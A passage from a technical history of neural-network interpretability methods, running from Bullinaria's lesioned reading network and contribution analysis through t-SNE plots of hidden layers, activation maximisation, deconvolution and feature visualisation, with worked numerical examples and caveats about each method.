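The projections were more useful for explaining what happened when Bullinaria damaged the network. Brain injuries can affect reading selectively. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes a patient with surface dyslexia, KT, who could read every regular and made-up word but only 47% of irregular words. Another patient, WB, had phonological dyslexia and could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists took this contrast as evidence that the brain has separate systems for pronunciation rules and for whole words.

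Bullinaria damaged his network in six ways. Five of them affected regular and exception words differently: shrinking all weights in proportion, reducing them, adding noise to them, removing random connections and removing random hidden units. All five produced errors like those of surface dyslexia, but none produced anything like phonological dyslexia.

The projection plot shows why for proportional shrinking. Bullinaria multiplied every weight and threshold by a factor γ between 0 and 1. At the output layer this changes nothing important, because the phoneme with the highest total still has the highest total. At the hidden layer it flattens the response. A unit with a total input of 5 has an activation of 0.993, but with γ = 0.2 its total is 1 and its activation is 0.73. As γ approaches 0, every hidden activation approaches 0.5, and every point moves towards the same position:

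A_j = ½ Σ_i w_ji − θ_j

These values were all strongly negative, with a mean of −50.3, so the points drifted across the plot in roughly parallel paths. The points that started closest to the border crossed it first. Most of these points represented rare exception words. After slight damage, the network usually gave these words the regular pronunciation, which is the typical error in surface dyslexia.

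This is stronger evidence than a picture alone, because the positions before damage help explain which words fail and in what order. But like the random changes to NETtalk's weights, it tests the whole network at once, so it cannot isolate the role of a single unit or direction.

### Contribution analysis

A way of assigning responsibility to single units had existed since 1989, when Sanger proposed contribution analysis. As Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, explain, he argued that a large weight may have little effect if the unit behind it is barely active, and a highly active unit may have little effect if its outgoing weight is small. He therefore multiplied the two. The contribution of hidden unit i to output unit j for input p is

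c_ijp = w_ji h_ip s_jp

where s_jp is 1 if the correct output is on and −1 if it is off. A positive contribution pushes the output towards the right answer and a negative one pushes it away.

Sanger applied this to a small version of NETtalk. The contributions formed a three-dimensional array, with one axis each for output units, hidden units and inputs. He ran PCA on slices of the array, taking a slice for one output unit to see which hidden units contributed to it together, or a slice for one hidden unit to see which outputs it contributed to.

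In the two-unit example, a always contributes 0 because its outgoing weight is 0. Without the sign, b contributes 20 or 30, against a bias of −25. So b accounts for all the variance in the contributions, although a accounted for 96% of the variance in the activations.

The result depends on how the researcher prepares the numbers. Many analysts standardise their variables before PCA, dividing each by its standard deviation. For a contribution with a non-zero weight, this gives

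w h / (|w| · sd(h)) = ± h / sd(h)

Standardising contributions cancels out the size of the weight, which was the reason for using contributions. In *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane trained networks to decide which of two interlocking spirals a point belonged to. Analyses of standardised contributions had revealed symmetries in the network's solution but had never separated one spiral from the other. Without standardisation, and without Sanger's sign for the correct answer, two components together separated all but 11 of the 97 points on each spiral.

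Those two components held 20.7% and 9.8% of the variance. The largest component, with 40.7%, followed the horizontal position of the input point. So even when a measure includes the outgoing weights, the direction with the most variance need not separate the answers. One reason is that contributions can cancel. Suppose the two-unit network had two copies of a, with outgoing weights of 50 and −50. Their contributions would always add to zero, but they would account for 98% of the variance in the contributions. PCA would again put a first, and the output would still depend only on b.

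Bullinaria instead used contributions to predict the effect of removing a unit or connection. Let C be one contribution divided by the output unit's total input, including the threshold. Removing that contribution multiplies the total by 1 − C. If C is greater than 1, the total changes sign and the output switches to the wrong answer. In the two-unit example, when b is 0.6 it contributes 30 to a total of 5, so C is 6 and setting b to zero turns the output off.

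He and Nick Chater had measured this ratio in a simpler model with different numbers of hidden units. In the smallest networks that could do the task, every input pattern depended on at least one contribution with C greater than 1. The proportion of such patterns fell as they added hidden units, reaching zero at about 150 units. Below that size, removing a single unit could look like the loss of a whole mental system. According to *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, some early network models that seemed to reproduce the contrast between patients such as KT and WB did so largely because individual units acted as "modules".

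Bullinaria found it worrying that a reasonably robust network needed tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units. This complicates the study of hidden activity. Ablating one unit in a small network can have dramatic effects that would not occur in a larger one, where a single ablation may change almost nothing. The spare units that protect the larger network also make it easy to find directions for meaningless groups.

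## 1995 to 2020: scatterplots of whole hidden layers

Bullinaria's projection needed an output code with one unit for each sound. A simpler plot, which marks every activation of a single hidden unit along a line, works with any output code. Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues drew such plots for a network that judged logical arguments and found that the points fell into separate bands (*Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, 1995). Later researchers plotted whole layers, and from 2008 many used t-SNE, which tries to keep similar activation vectors close together in the plot.

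### Bands in single units

The logic network had 14 input units, ten hidden units and three output units. It learned to classify 576 arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B", by type and validity. Berkeley describes the procedure in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*. After training, the researcher freezes the weights, runs all the patterns through the network again and plots one dot per pattern for each hidden unit. The horizontal position shows the activation, and a random vertical shift keeps the dots from overlapping. If the dots form bands, the researcher looks in each band for "definite features", which are input bits that have the same value for every pattern in the band, or pairs of bits that are always equal or always opposite.

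Hidden unit 8 had three bands of 192 patterns each, with mean activations of 0.03, 0.11 and 0.82. The first contained every argument with "or", the second every argument with "if... then", and the third every argument with "not both... and". Most units had less clear-cut bands. Unit 3, for example, had a band of 456 patterns near zero with no definite features, and a band of 86 patterns near 0.99 in which two pairs of letters always matched.

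These bands depended on an unusual kind of unit, the value unit, which passes its total input z through a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, such as exp(−πz²), instead of a sigmoid. It is fully on when z is 0 and nearly off when z is far from 0 in either direction. If z = x1 − x2, the activation is 1 when the two inputs are equal and 0.04 when they differ by 1. Patterns in a high band therefore tend to satisfy an equation such as x1 = x2, which is the kind of regularity that definite features describe.

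Berkeley says that the method was designed for value units. Sigmoid units can also produce bands, but their bands may be harder to interpret. Take a sigmoid unit with three binary inputs:

h = σ(20x1 + 20x2 + 20x3 − 30)

A hidden unit that follows a majority rule on three binary inputs has an activation near 1 when at least two inputs are on and near 0 otherwise, so its density plot would show two sharp bands. The patterns in the upper band are 110, 101, 011 and 111. Although the rule is simple, this band has no definite features, because no bit is constant across the four patterns and no two bits are always equal or always opposite.

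Small bands have the opposite problem, because they can have definite features by chance. Across six random patterns, any one bit is constant with probability 1/32, and any two bits are always equal or always opposite with the same probability. Nine input bits give 45 possible features (nine single bits and 36 pairs), so a band of six patterns grouped at random would have about 1.4 definite features on average. Real inputs are not random, but this is why a band of 192 patterns is better evidence than a band of six.

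The bands were more informative in combination than individually. Every valid argument of the form "If A then B; A; therefore B" produced the same ten bands, one in each hidden unit. The definite features of these bands nearly matched the textbook rule for this kind of argument. They lacked only the condition that "B" must be negated in both places or in neither, which the training set did not require the network to check.

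Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, argued that most bands have no such simple meaning by themselves. They trained a network with six hidden units on 312 questions about six family trees shaped like Hinton's. Two units identified the family. Bands in the other four corresponded to loose groups of questions, and only the combination of bands identified a person. The labelled bands were therefore closer to a distributed code than to a set of symbols.

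### Corners of a polygon

Duch (2003), in *Coloring black boxes*, plotted all of a network's outputs together. He gave each class one corner of a regular polygon and placed each training example according to its output activations. If S is the centre of the polygon, v_j is the corner for class j and o_j is the activation of that class's output unit, the example appears at

S + Σ_j o_j (v_j − S)

An example that switches on only one output lands on that class's corner. With three classes, the outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) land 80% of the way from the centre to the first corner. So do (0.8, 0, 0), because equal amounts of all three outputs cancel out. Examples that switch on no output therefore land at the centre, as do examples that switch on all three.

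Duch's main data set had 13 chemical measurements for each of 178 Italian wines made from three varieties of grape. Two hidden units are enough to separate the varieties perfectly. Duch found that with only one, the wines of one variety reached their corner of the triangle, while the other two varieties stayed in the middle. Thirty hidden units were too many. That network made no errors on the two thirds of the wines used for training, but several of the remaining wines landed near the centre, where all the outputs were small.

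He also used the plot to choose the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights similar to Hinton's weight decay. Without the penalty, the training examples collapsed into the three corners, and when he added 5% random noise to the measurements, some of the noisy examples moved onto the lines between the corners and the centre. With a strong penalty, the training examples formed looser clusters, and nearly all the noisy ones stayed near the correct corner.

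Adding noise also revealed differences between networks with the same accuracy. Two networks each made one error on the training wines, but with 2% noise they tended to confuse different pairs of varieties. If one kind of mistake is more serious than the other, this is a good reason to prefer one network. On satellite measurements of five soil types, Duch picked one example of each type and made 100 noisy copies of it. The copies stayed together for three of the types. For the other two, many drifted to the centre and some landed in the wrong cluster. Adding noise tests the network's behaviour near those examples, but it does not show which hidden units are responsible.

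### Where hidden activity can go

Three hidden units with activations between 0 and 1 give an activation space shaped like a cube, with eight corners. Each further unit doubles the number of corners. Duch (2004), in *Visualization of hidden node activity in neural networks*, projected this hypercube onto a flat lattice of its corners and used plots of hidden activity to study parity problems. His networks had radial-basis units, which respond to the distance r between the input and a stored centre:

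h = exp(−βr²)

A larger β makes the response narrower. Duch reported that, depending on a network's parameters, its hidden activity can reach only some parts of the hypercube. He called these parts admissible spaces.

Exclusive-or is the smallest parity problem, and it can be worked out by hand. Suppose h1 has its centre at (0, 0), h2 has its centre at (1, 1), and β is 1:

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 |
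|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.000 | 0.135 | 1.135 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.736 |
| 1, 1 | 0.135 | 1.000 | 1.135 |

The line h1 + h2 = 0.9 separates the two answers. Both units equal 0.607 halfway between the centres. No input can raise both above that value, so no input reaches the corner of the square where both are fully on.

The plot also shows whether β is a sensible choice. The two answers differ in h1 + h2 by

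1 + e^(−2β) − 2e^(−β) = (1 − e^(−β))²

which is 0.40 for β = 1. For β = 0.1 it is only 0.009. All the points then crowd together near the corner where both units are on, and the output unit needs weights about 44 times as large to separate them equally well. For β = 10 the gap is almost 1, but each hidden unit now responds to just one of the four inputs. The network has memorised cases, and in the same style it would need eight hidden units for strings of four digits.

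### How t-SNE arranges points

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It gives up on showing every distance accurately and concentrates on neighbours. For each point i, it converts the distances d_ij to the other points into probabilities:

p_j|i = exp(−d_ij²/2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik²/2σ_i²)

The sum covers every point k except i. Suppose there are three other points, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from point i. With σ_i = 1, their probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The method averages p_j|i and p_i|j and divides by the number of points to get one value p_ij for each pair.

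It then places the points on the page, usually at random, and calculates a matching set of probabilities q_ij. These are proportional to 1/(1 + e_ij²), where e_ij is the distance on the page. This curve falls more slowly than the Gaussian, which leaves room to spread out points that were only moderately far apart. Finally, t-SNE moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch:

Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

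Placing two close neighbours far apart adds a lot to this cost. Placing two distant points close together adds much less.

The user chooses a perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that should count for each point, and t-SNE finds the σ_i that gives it. If the three distances above were 2, 4 and 6, t-SNE would double σ_i and get the same probabilities, so a loose cluster and a tight one can end up the same size on the page.

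Gaps between clusters are unreliable too. The numerator of p_j|i is about 10^−22 at a distance of 10σ_i and about 10^−87 at 20σ_i, so a pair at either distance has practically no effect on the layout. Cantareira, Etemad and Paulovich (2020), in *Exploring Neural Network Hidden Layer Activity Using Vector Fields*, cite work by Martin Wattenberg and colleagues for the same warning, and add that the observed distances change with the perplexity.

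Even the sharpness of the clusters can be misleading. Adding the same constant to every squared distance does not change the probabilities p_j|i, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. If two groups have squared distances of 1 within each group and 25 between them, points in different groups are five times as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance, which is what happens if each point also has a large activation on a unit of its own, makes the distances 31.6 within groups and 32.0 between them, a difference of about 1%. From the same starting positions, t-SNE would draw exactly the same two clusters in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from the plot which set of distances produced it.

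UMAP, a related method from 2018, has a loss function with a second term that penalises placing dissimilar points close together. It also adjusts the scale around each point, so a cluster's size in the plot is not a reliable measure of its spread in the data either. Cantareira and colleagues chose it as a "reasonable compromise" between showing neighbourhoods and showing larger distances.

### Digits, house numbers and photographs

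Most researchers had used such plots to illustrate that a network worked well. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017), Rauber, Fadel and colleagues examined what else could be learned from them. They used two networks and three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). One network had four hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The other was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image.

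In one study, researchers recorded hidden activations for 2,000 test images and plotted them with t-SNE, which did not use the class labels. To measure how well the classes separated in the plot, they calculated the share of each point's six nearest neighbours that belonged to the same class as the point.

| Images | What they plotted | Neighbours in the same class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89.1% |
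| MNIST | Last hidden layer, before training | 83.8% |
| MNIST | Last hidden layer, after training | 98.4% |
| SVHN | Last hidden layer, before training | 20.9% |
| SVHN | First hidden layer, after training | 52.8% |
| SVHN | Last hidden layer, after training | 67.0% |
| SVHN | Last hidden layer of the convolutional network, after training | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Last hidden layer of the convolutional network, after training | 53.4% |

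The plots made before training provide a comparison that the studies of NETtalk and Elman's word network lacked. For MNIST, random weights preserved most of the separation already present in the pixels, so a neat plot of the trained layer alone would have been poor evidence of learning. The evidence is much stronger for the house numbers, where the separation was weak before training and improved from the first layer to the last.

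The CIFAR-10 result shows that a plot can also make a network look worse than it is. The network classified 78.7% of these test images correctly, although only 53.4% of neighbours in the plot shared a class. Its output units used only weighted sums of the last hidden layer, so the classes must have been fairly well separated along the directions defined by those weights. Like PCA, t-SNE ignores the outgoing weights. Rauber and colleagues acknowledged that poor separation in a plot does not necessarily mean that the task is difficult.

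Their most useful discovery came from the house numbers, where each digit formed two clusters, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and one of light digits on dark backgrounds. They suspected that this difference made the task harder, so they converted the images to grey outlines that are bright at a digit's edges whether the digit is dark or light. When they retrained the networks, the double clusters disappeared, and accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the ordinary network and by 0.65 for the convolutional one.

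The retraining is good evidence that the clusters reflected a real difference between the images. It is weaker evidence that the split in the hidden layer caused errors, because the conversion also removed colour and smooth shading. Utrecht University's *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, a short summary of the study, calls the distinction useless to learn. But a network can keep information it does not need and still answer correctly, as the 15-unit network for the Reber grammar did. The output units could have treated both clusters of 3s as the same digit.

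### Hidden units as points

Rauber and colleagues also made a plot in which each point is a hidden unit. They defined the distance between two units as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between their activations over the test images. Two units with a correlation of 0.9 or −0.9 are therefore 0.1 apart. For this plot they used multidimensional scaling instead of t-SNE because they wanted to preserve distances across the whole layer.

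Rauber and colleagues then coloured each unit by how well it distinguished the handwritten digit 8 from the other digits. The units that did this best were scattered across the plot before training and close together afterwards. Strongly correlated units are bound to be about equally good at picking out an 8, so neighbours were likely to have similar colours. The change with training is more informative because it shows that many units came to vary together in a way that matched the class. They concluded that these sets of units "work together" in classification, but did not test this by removing a set and counting the errors.

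In the convolutional network for house numbers, they connected this plot with the plot of images. Hidden unit 460 was closely associated with the digit 3. Its activation was high for one of the two clusters of 3s, the one with light backgrounds, and for a 5 on a light background that looked rather like a 3.

### Paths between plots

A single plot shows one layer at one moment in training. Comparing two t-SNE plots is risky because t-SNE fits only the distances between plotted points, so rotating or reflecting the whole plot leaves the fit equally good. A point could be at (3, 0) in one plot and (−3, 0) in the next even if no activation had changed. Different starting positions can also produce different arrangements of the clusters.

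Rauber and colleagues followed images from layer to layer by plotting the first layer and using its positions as the starting point for every layer's plot. To follow training, they plotted the activations from six stages together, 12,000 points in all, so they didn't have to align separate plots. They joined the points for each image into a trail and bundled similar trails. The trails for MNIST fanned out from a dark, mixed centre into separate classes.

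Cantareira, Paulovich and Etemad, in *Visualizing Learning Space in Neural Network Hidden Layers*, objected that the trails were cluttered and that the shared starting point did not reliably align the plots. In their later paper, they instead aligned the plots while UMAP was arranging them. For each plot, the method minimises

C = (1 − λ) C_UMAP + λγ C_align

where C_align grows with the distance between each point and its average position over all the plots, λ sets the strength of the alignment and γ is a scaling factor. They used λ = 0.1.

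Alignment introduces its own distortion. In a simplified example, suppose a point belongs at 0 in one plot and at 10 in the next, and both costs are squared distances. With λ = 0.1, the point appears at 0.5 and 9.5, so it seems to move 9 units instead of 10. With λ = 0.5, it appears at 2.5 and 7.5, so it seems to move only 5 units. Cantareira and colleagues warned that forced alignment can distort the layout and that readers should not mistake its effects for patterns in the data.

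A vector field summarised the paths, using arrows to show the general direction of movement across the plot. For a network trained on MNIST, the arrows pointed outwards as the classes separated. The method also measures how badly each image's path fits the field. One of the worst-fitting paths belonged to an image that crossed the plot quickly and changed groups during training, which made it a good candidate for closer inspection. The arrows can mislead, because the longest ones are not always where most of the points moved.

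### Debugging and explanation

A plot used for debugging only has to direct someone to the right image or setting, because a separate check can then show whether something is wrong. The convolutional network made only two errors on a sample of house-number images from the training set. Rauber and colleagues located both in the plot and found that one of the images had the wrong label. That finding holds whether or not t-SNE drew the distances accurately. Similarly, Utrecht University recommends extra training on the digit 4 because its trails separated less clearly than those of other digits. That advice may be wrong, but anyone can test it by retraining the network.

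An explanation of how the network works needs to be tested by changing the hidden activity itself. For the house numbers, an experimenter could take the average difference between the light-background and dark-background clusters of a digit, add it to the activation vectors in the dark cluster, and run the output layer again. If the answers stayed the same, they would not depend on the separation by background, which is the most visible feature of the plot. For unit 460, the experimenter could set its activation to zero and count how many 3s on light backgrounds the network then misread. Because the layer has 512 units, removing one might change very little, so the experimenter would also need to remove the correlated units around it and compare the resulting errors with those from removing an equal number of units chosen at random.

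## 2009 to 2026: images built to excite a unit, and tests of what they explain

A scatterplot can show that a hidden unit responds to 3s on light backgrounds, but not which lines or shades in those images raise its activation. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues proposed building an input that makes a chosen unit as active as possible, then viewing that input as an image. They called this activation maximisation, and researchers now call the wider practice feature visualisation. The method works at any depth, including in layers where weight diagrams are unreadable. The images became clearer over the next decade, but much of that clarity came from constraints researchers added.

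### Climbing the gradient

Erhan and colleagues froze the weights and looked for

x* = arg max h(x), with ‖x‖ = ρ

where h is the unit's total input and ρ is a fixed length for the input vector. Without a limit on length, a brighter copy of almost any good input would score higher still.

The input that most excites a first-layer unit can be calculated from its weights, without a search. If the weights are (3, 4) and every input has length 1, the weighted sum 3x1 + 4x2 equals 5, the length of the weight vector, times the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. The sum is largest when the two point the same way, which happens at (0.6, 0.8). This input is a scaled copy of the weights, so a picture of it contains the same pattern as the unit's block in a Hinton diagram.

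The effect of each pixel on a deeper unit depends on which units in between are active, so the unit has no single weight vector over the pixels. It can also have several best inputs. In the hand-set exclusive-or network, the output unit's total is 9.998 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 6.95 at (0.71, 0.71), which lies between them on the circle of inputs with length 1. A search for the best input could end at either (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on where it started.

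The search is gradient ascent. It uses back-propagation, but changes the input instead of the weights:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Calculate how the unit's total input would change with each pixel.
3. Shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the total: x ← x + η ∂h/∂x, where η is the step size.
4. Rescale the image to length ρ, and repeat until the total stops rising.

They tried this on two kinds of three-layer network, trained without labels on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. The images for some third-layer units looked rather like digits in the networks trained on digits, and some units in the networks trained on natural images produced corners. To their surprise, nine random starts usually led to much the same image for a unit. They also showed each unit's best image to the other units in its layer and found that it mostly excited the unit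 it was made for.

With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, however, different starting points no longer led to the same picture. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked only because their images were simple. The networks that researchers most wanted to understand after 2012 had photographs more than 200 pixels wide as input.

### Projecting activity back into a photograph

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, started from real photographs instead of noise. Their network resembled the one Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues built in 2012 to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. Each filter in such a network produces a feature map, a grid with one activation for each position in the image. Max-pooling then shrinks the map by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood.

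Their method, deconvolution, runs the network backwards from a single activation:

1. Run a photograph through the network and record where the largest value was in each pooling neighbourhood. These positions are called switches.
2. Keep the activation of interest and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Put each value back at the position its switch recorded, set negative values to zero, and apply the layer's filters in reverse.
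4. Repeat for each layer below until the result is an image.

For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine strongest activations in the validation images, projected back to pixels, beside the original patches. The nine patches for one layer 5 map seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed the grass in the background. Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, layer 3 to textures, and layer 4 to more specific things, such as dogs' faces.

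Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, showed that deconvolution is almost the same calculation as the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. The two differ only at the rectified linear units. The gradient calculation passes a value back through a unit if that unit was active in the forward pass, whereas deconvolution passes the value back if it is positive. For example, if −2 reaches an active unit, the gradient calculation keeps it and deconvolution replaces it with 0. If +2 reaches an inactive unit, the gradient calculation replaces it with 0 and deconvolution keeps it.

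This small change makes the pictures cleaner but may also make them less informative. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) projected the scores for several randomly chosen classes back into a photograph of a tabby cat. The plain gradient was noisy but changed greatly from class to class. Deconvolution and guided back-propagation, a variant that applies both rules at the rectified units, each gave nearly the same clear picture for every class.

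They explain this mathematically by showing that, in a three-layer network with random weights and enough filters, guided back-propagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class it starts from. Deconvolution returns noise in that network, but with max-pooling added, the switches make deconvolution behave much like guided back-propagation. Consistent with this, Springenberg and colleagues had found in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) that deconvolution gave no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of a network without max-pooling. Much of the fine detail in these pictures therefore comes from the input photograph.

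Nie and colleagues varied the output class, while Zeiler and Fergus had compared hidden feature maps, so the criticism doesn't show that Zeiler and Fergus were wrong about the grass. But a sharp outline in a projection is poor evidence that the outline affected the unit's activation.

Zeiler and Fergus got better evidence by changing the photographs. They slid a grey square across each one and recorded the activity of the strongest layer-5 feature map and the network's classification. The map's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection, so the projections at least showed the right location. But the strongest map did not always respond to what mattered most for the classification. In a photograph of a car, it responded to text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. In another photograph, it responded to faces, but the classification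 depended on a dog.

The projections also led to a better network. Pictures of the first two layers of Krizhevsky's design showed few filters for medium-sized detail and a pattern of artefacts that Zeiler and Fergus blamed on the filters moving four pixels at a time. They reduced the filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and the step from four pixels to two. The share of validation images whose correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1% for their copy of the old design to 16.5%. As with the mislabelled house number, anyone can check this improvement without trusting the pictures. The improvement doesn't fully confirm the diagnosis, because they changed the filter size and the step together.

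### Pictures of a class

Simonyan and colleagues also applied activation maximisation to an ImageNet network. They chose output units, so they knew what each picture ought to show. They replaced the fixed length with a penalty and maximised

S_c(x) − λ‖x‖²

where S_c is the score for class c. For a linear unit this changes little. The best input is w/2λ, so weights of (3, 4) and λ = 2.5 give (0.6, 0.8) again. In the deep network it gave faintly recognisable images that combined several aspects of a class in one picture.

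"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" maximised S_c, the class's score before the softmax, the classifier's last step, which converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It used the score because an image can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of its rivals. With two classes scoring 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. Lowering the second score to −5 raises this to 0.999 without adding anything that resembles the first class. The paper reported that maximising the probability gave less distinct pictures.

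Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, combined several kinds of picture in one program. The program displayed every activation in a layer while a webcam filmed whatever the user held up. The fifth convolutional layer appeared as 256 small grey images, one per feature map, each 13 × 13 with positions matching those in the camera image. Users could move around, change the lighting or cover an object and see which maps responded.

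Feature map 151 responded to faces at different sizes and angles, although ImageNet has no class for faces. The nine training images that excited it most all contained human faces, but the live display showed that it also responded to a cat's face. Map 2 responded most to dogs' faces. It also responded to flowers on a blanket, which appeared faintly in the images built to excite it but not in its nine strongest training images. Yosinski and colleagues concluded from detectors like these that the codes in the later convolutional layers were surprisingly local, though they acknowledged that not all the features matched natural parts of objects.

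Their built images were clearer than earlier ones because they regularised the search, adjusting the image after every step:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

Here a is the unit's activation and r is the adjustment. They used four kinds of adjustment: shrinking all the pixel values, blurring, zeroing faint pixels, and zeroing pixels that contributed little to the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept the four combinations that they thought complemented each other best.

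Choosing settings by looking at the results is reasonable if the aim is a readable picture, but it favours pictures that match what people expect. The paper reports no test of whether the chosen settings helped anyone predict a unit's response to new photographs. It does report that a viewer could guess the class from a set of these images in nearly every case. This is less reassuring for hidden units, because they have no label to check a guess against.

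### What the constraints add

Without regularisation, the search usually ends in fine, high-contrast noise that excites the unit strongly but shows nothing recognisable. There are at least two explanations, though neither group that proposed them claimed to understand the noise fully. Yosinski and colleagues noted that first-layer filters for coarse patterns had a much higher average activation than those for fine patterns, 90 against 5.4 for the five most extreme filters of each kind. To take account of both, units in the next layer may need larger weights on the fine filters, which would give small changes in fine detail an outsized effect on the gradient. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, thought that pooling and filters that skip pixels were an important part of the cause, because both create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

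Olah and colleagues placed the remedies on a scale from no regularisation to searching a set of real images. They described three families in between: penalising fine detail, requiring an image to still excite the unit after small transformations, and using a second model that has learned what natural images look like.

| Constraint | What it contributes to the picture |
|---|---|
| Fixed length or shrinking pixels | Moderate contrast, without a few extreme pixels |
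| Blurring, or a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels | Smooth areas, at the cost of some real edges |
| Setting weak pixels to zero | An isolated object on an empty background |
| Random shifts, rotations and changes of size | Patterns that do not depend on exact position |
| Adjusting for colour correlations in the training images | A search that favours natural colour combinations |
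| A learned image generator | Realistic textures, objects and layouts |

Adding a penalty of 5(x1 − x2)² on the difference between the two pixels, with λ still at 2.5, moves the linear unit's best input from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.68, 0.72). The weights are still 3 and 4, but the picture is now an almost uniform grey. A person who saw only the picture would conclude that the unit barely distinguished the pixels.

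A learned generator can mislead by adding detail of its own. If nearly every bicycle in its training photographs has a rider, the generator may draw a rider whether or not the unit responds to one. Olah and colleagues observed that such methods give the most photorealistic results but leave it unclear what came from the network being studied and what came from the generator.

They made their own images without a generator. They optimised each one for 2,560 steps, and at every step they shifted it by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They adjusted the waves that add up to the image rather than individual pixels, and scaled them so that coarse and fine waves had equal energy. This changes the route the search takes but not which images score best. They couldn't tell whether it only made the search faster or also led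 it to different solutions.

A single picture can show just one of the things a unit responds to. Researchers therefore built several images at once, optimising them to excite the unit and to differ from one another. One unit's ordinary picture suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads, with two eyes and curved edges. Some of the varied pictures had no eyes, which suggested that fur texture mattered more. Real images broadly confirmed this, and those that excited the unit included one of a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur.

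This is a good way to use the method, because the varied pictures led to a prediction that real images could have refuted. But rewarding variety can also add irrelevant features, such as stray eyes, just because they make the pictures differ. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had instead tried starting the search from different kinds of real image, but Olah and colleagues judged this only a limited success.

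### Strongest-activating images and atlases

Showing the real images that most excite a unit avoids artificial noise and needs no regularisation. Erhan and colleagues considered this in 2009 but saw that it would be hard to decide how many images to show and to tell what they have in common. If every image that excites a unit shows a dog on grass, a viewer can't tell from them whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass. Building an image to excite the unit can help to separate the two, because the search doesn't favour adding grass unless it raises the activation.

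Real images show how the unit behaves on the kind of input it normally receives. They can also cover moderate activations, whereas an image built to excite the unit shows only an extreme. Researchers often give up this advantage by showing only the few real images that activate the unit most strongly. The top nine images are 0.018% of a validation set of 50,000, and a similar selection left out the flowers that excited map 2. A sample taken at several levels of activation would have a better chance of including them.

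Activation atlases, introduced in 2019, apply feature visualisation to whole activation vectors instead of single units. The method records vectors for many images and arranges them on a page with t-SNE or UMAP. It then divides the page into a grid, averages the vectors in each cell, and builds an image for each average. The result looks like a map, with related images in neighbouring cells.

An atlas shows combinations of units that are active together on real inputs, which a catalogue of single units cannot do. But the gaps between its regions depend on the layout method, the average in a cell may be far from every vector in it, and the regularisers affect how each image looks. An atlas is therefore most useful for finding a suspicious combination, such as an object that appears only with one background, which researchers can then test with altered photographs.

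### Readable units and important units

Activation maximisation works for any direction in activation space, not just the axes that correspond to single units. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random directions seemed as meaningful as single units, but Bau, Zhou and colleagues found in *Network Dissection* (2017) that single units were interpretable more often. Olah and colleagues described their experience as broadly consistent with both findings, in that random directions often seemed interpretable, but at a lower rate than single units.

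The axes of activation space are therefore special to some degree. If training were equally likely to produce a layer or a rotated copy of it, single units would be no easier to interpret than other directions. But the match between single units and interpretable directions is far from complete. One unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which suggests that single units may not be the right elements for understanding a network.

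A unit that is easy to interpret need not be important to the network's performance. Morcos and colleagues tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) by ablating feature maps and comparing the effect on performance with each map's class selectivity, a measure of how much its responses differ between classes. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, more selective maps tended to matter less (rank correlation −0.428). This relationship came mostly from early layers and was absent in later ones.

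Later experiments complicated the result. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), removing one unit at a time gave the same result in another 2018 study, but removing many units together showed that selectivity was mildly beneficial. Also in 2018, Ukita studied selectivity for the angle of a line instead of for a class, and found that removing the units most selective for angle harmed accuracy more than removing the least selective ones.

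Redundancy may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose two hidden units, a and b, always have the same activation, either 0 or 1, and the output is σ(10a + 10b − 5). When both are on, the input to σ is 15 and the output is nearly 1. Removing one unit reduces the input to 5 but the output is still 0.993, so neither unit appears to matter. Removing both reduces the output to 0.007, which is the wrong answer. Spare units in Bullinaria's reading network similarly hid the effect of losing any one unit.

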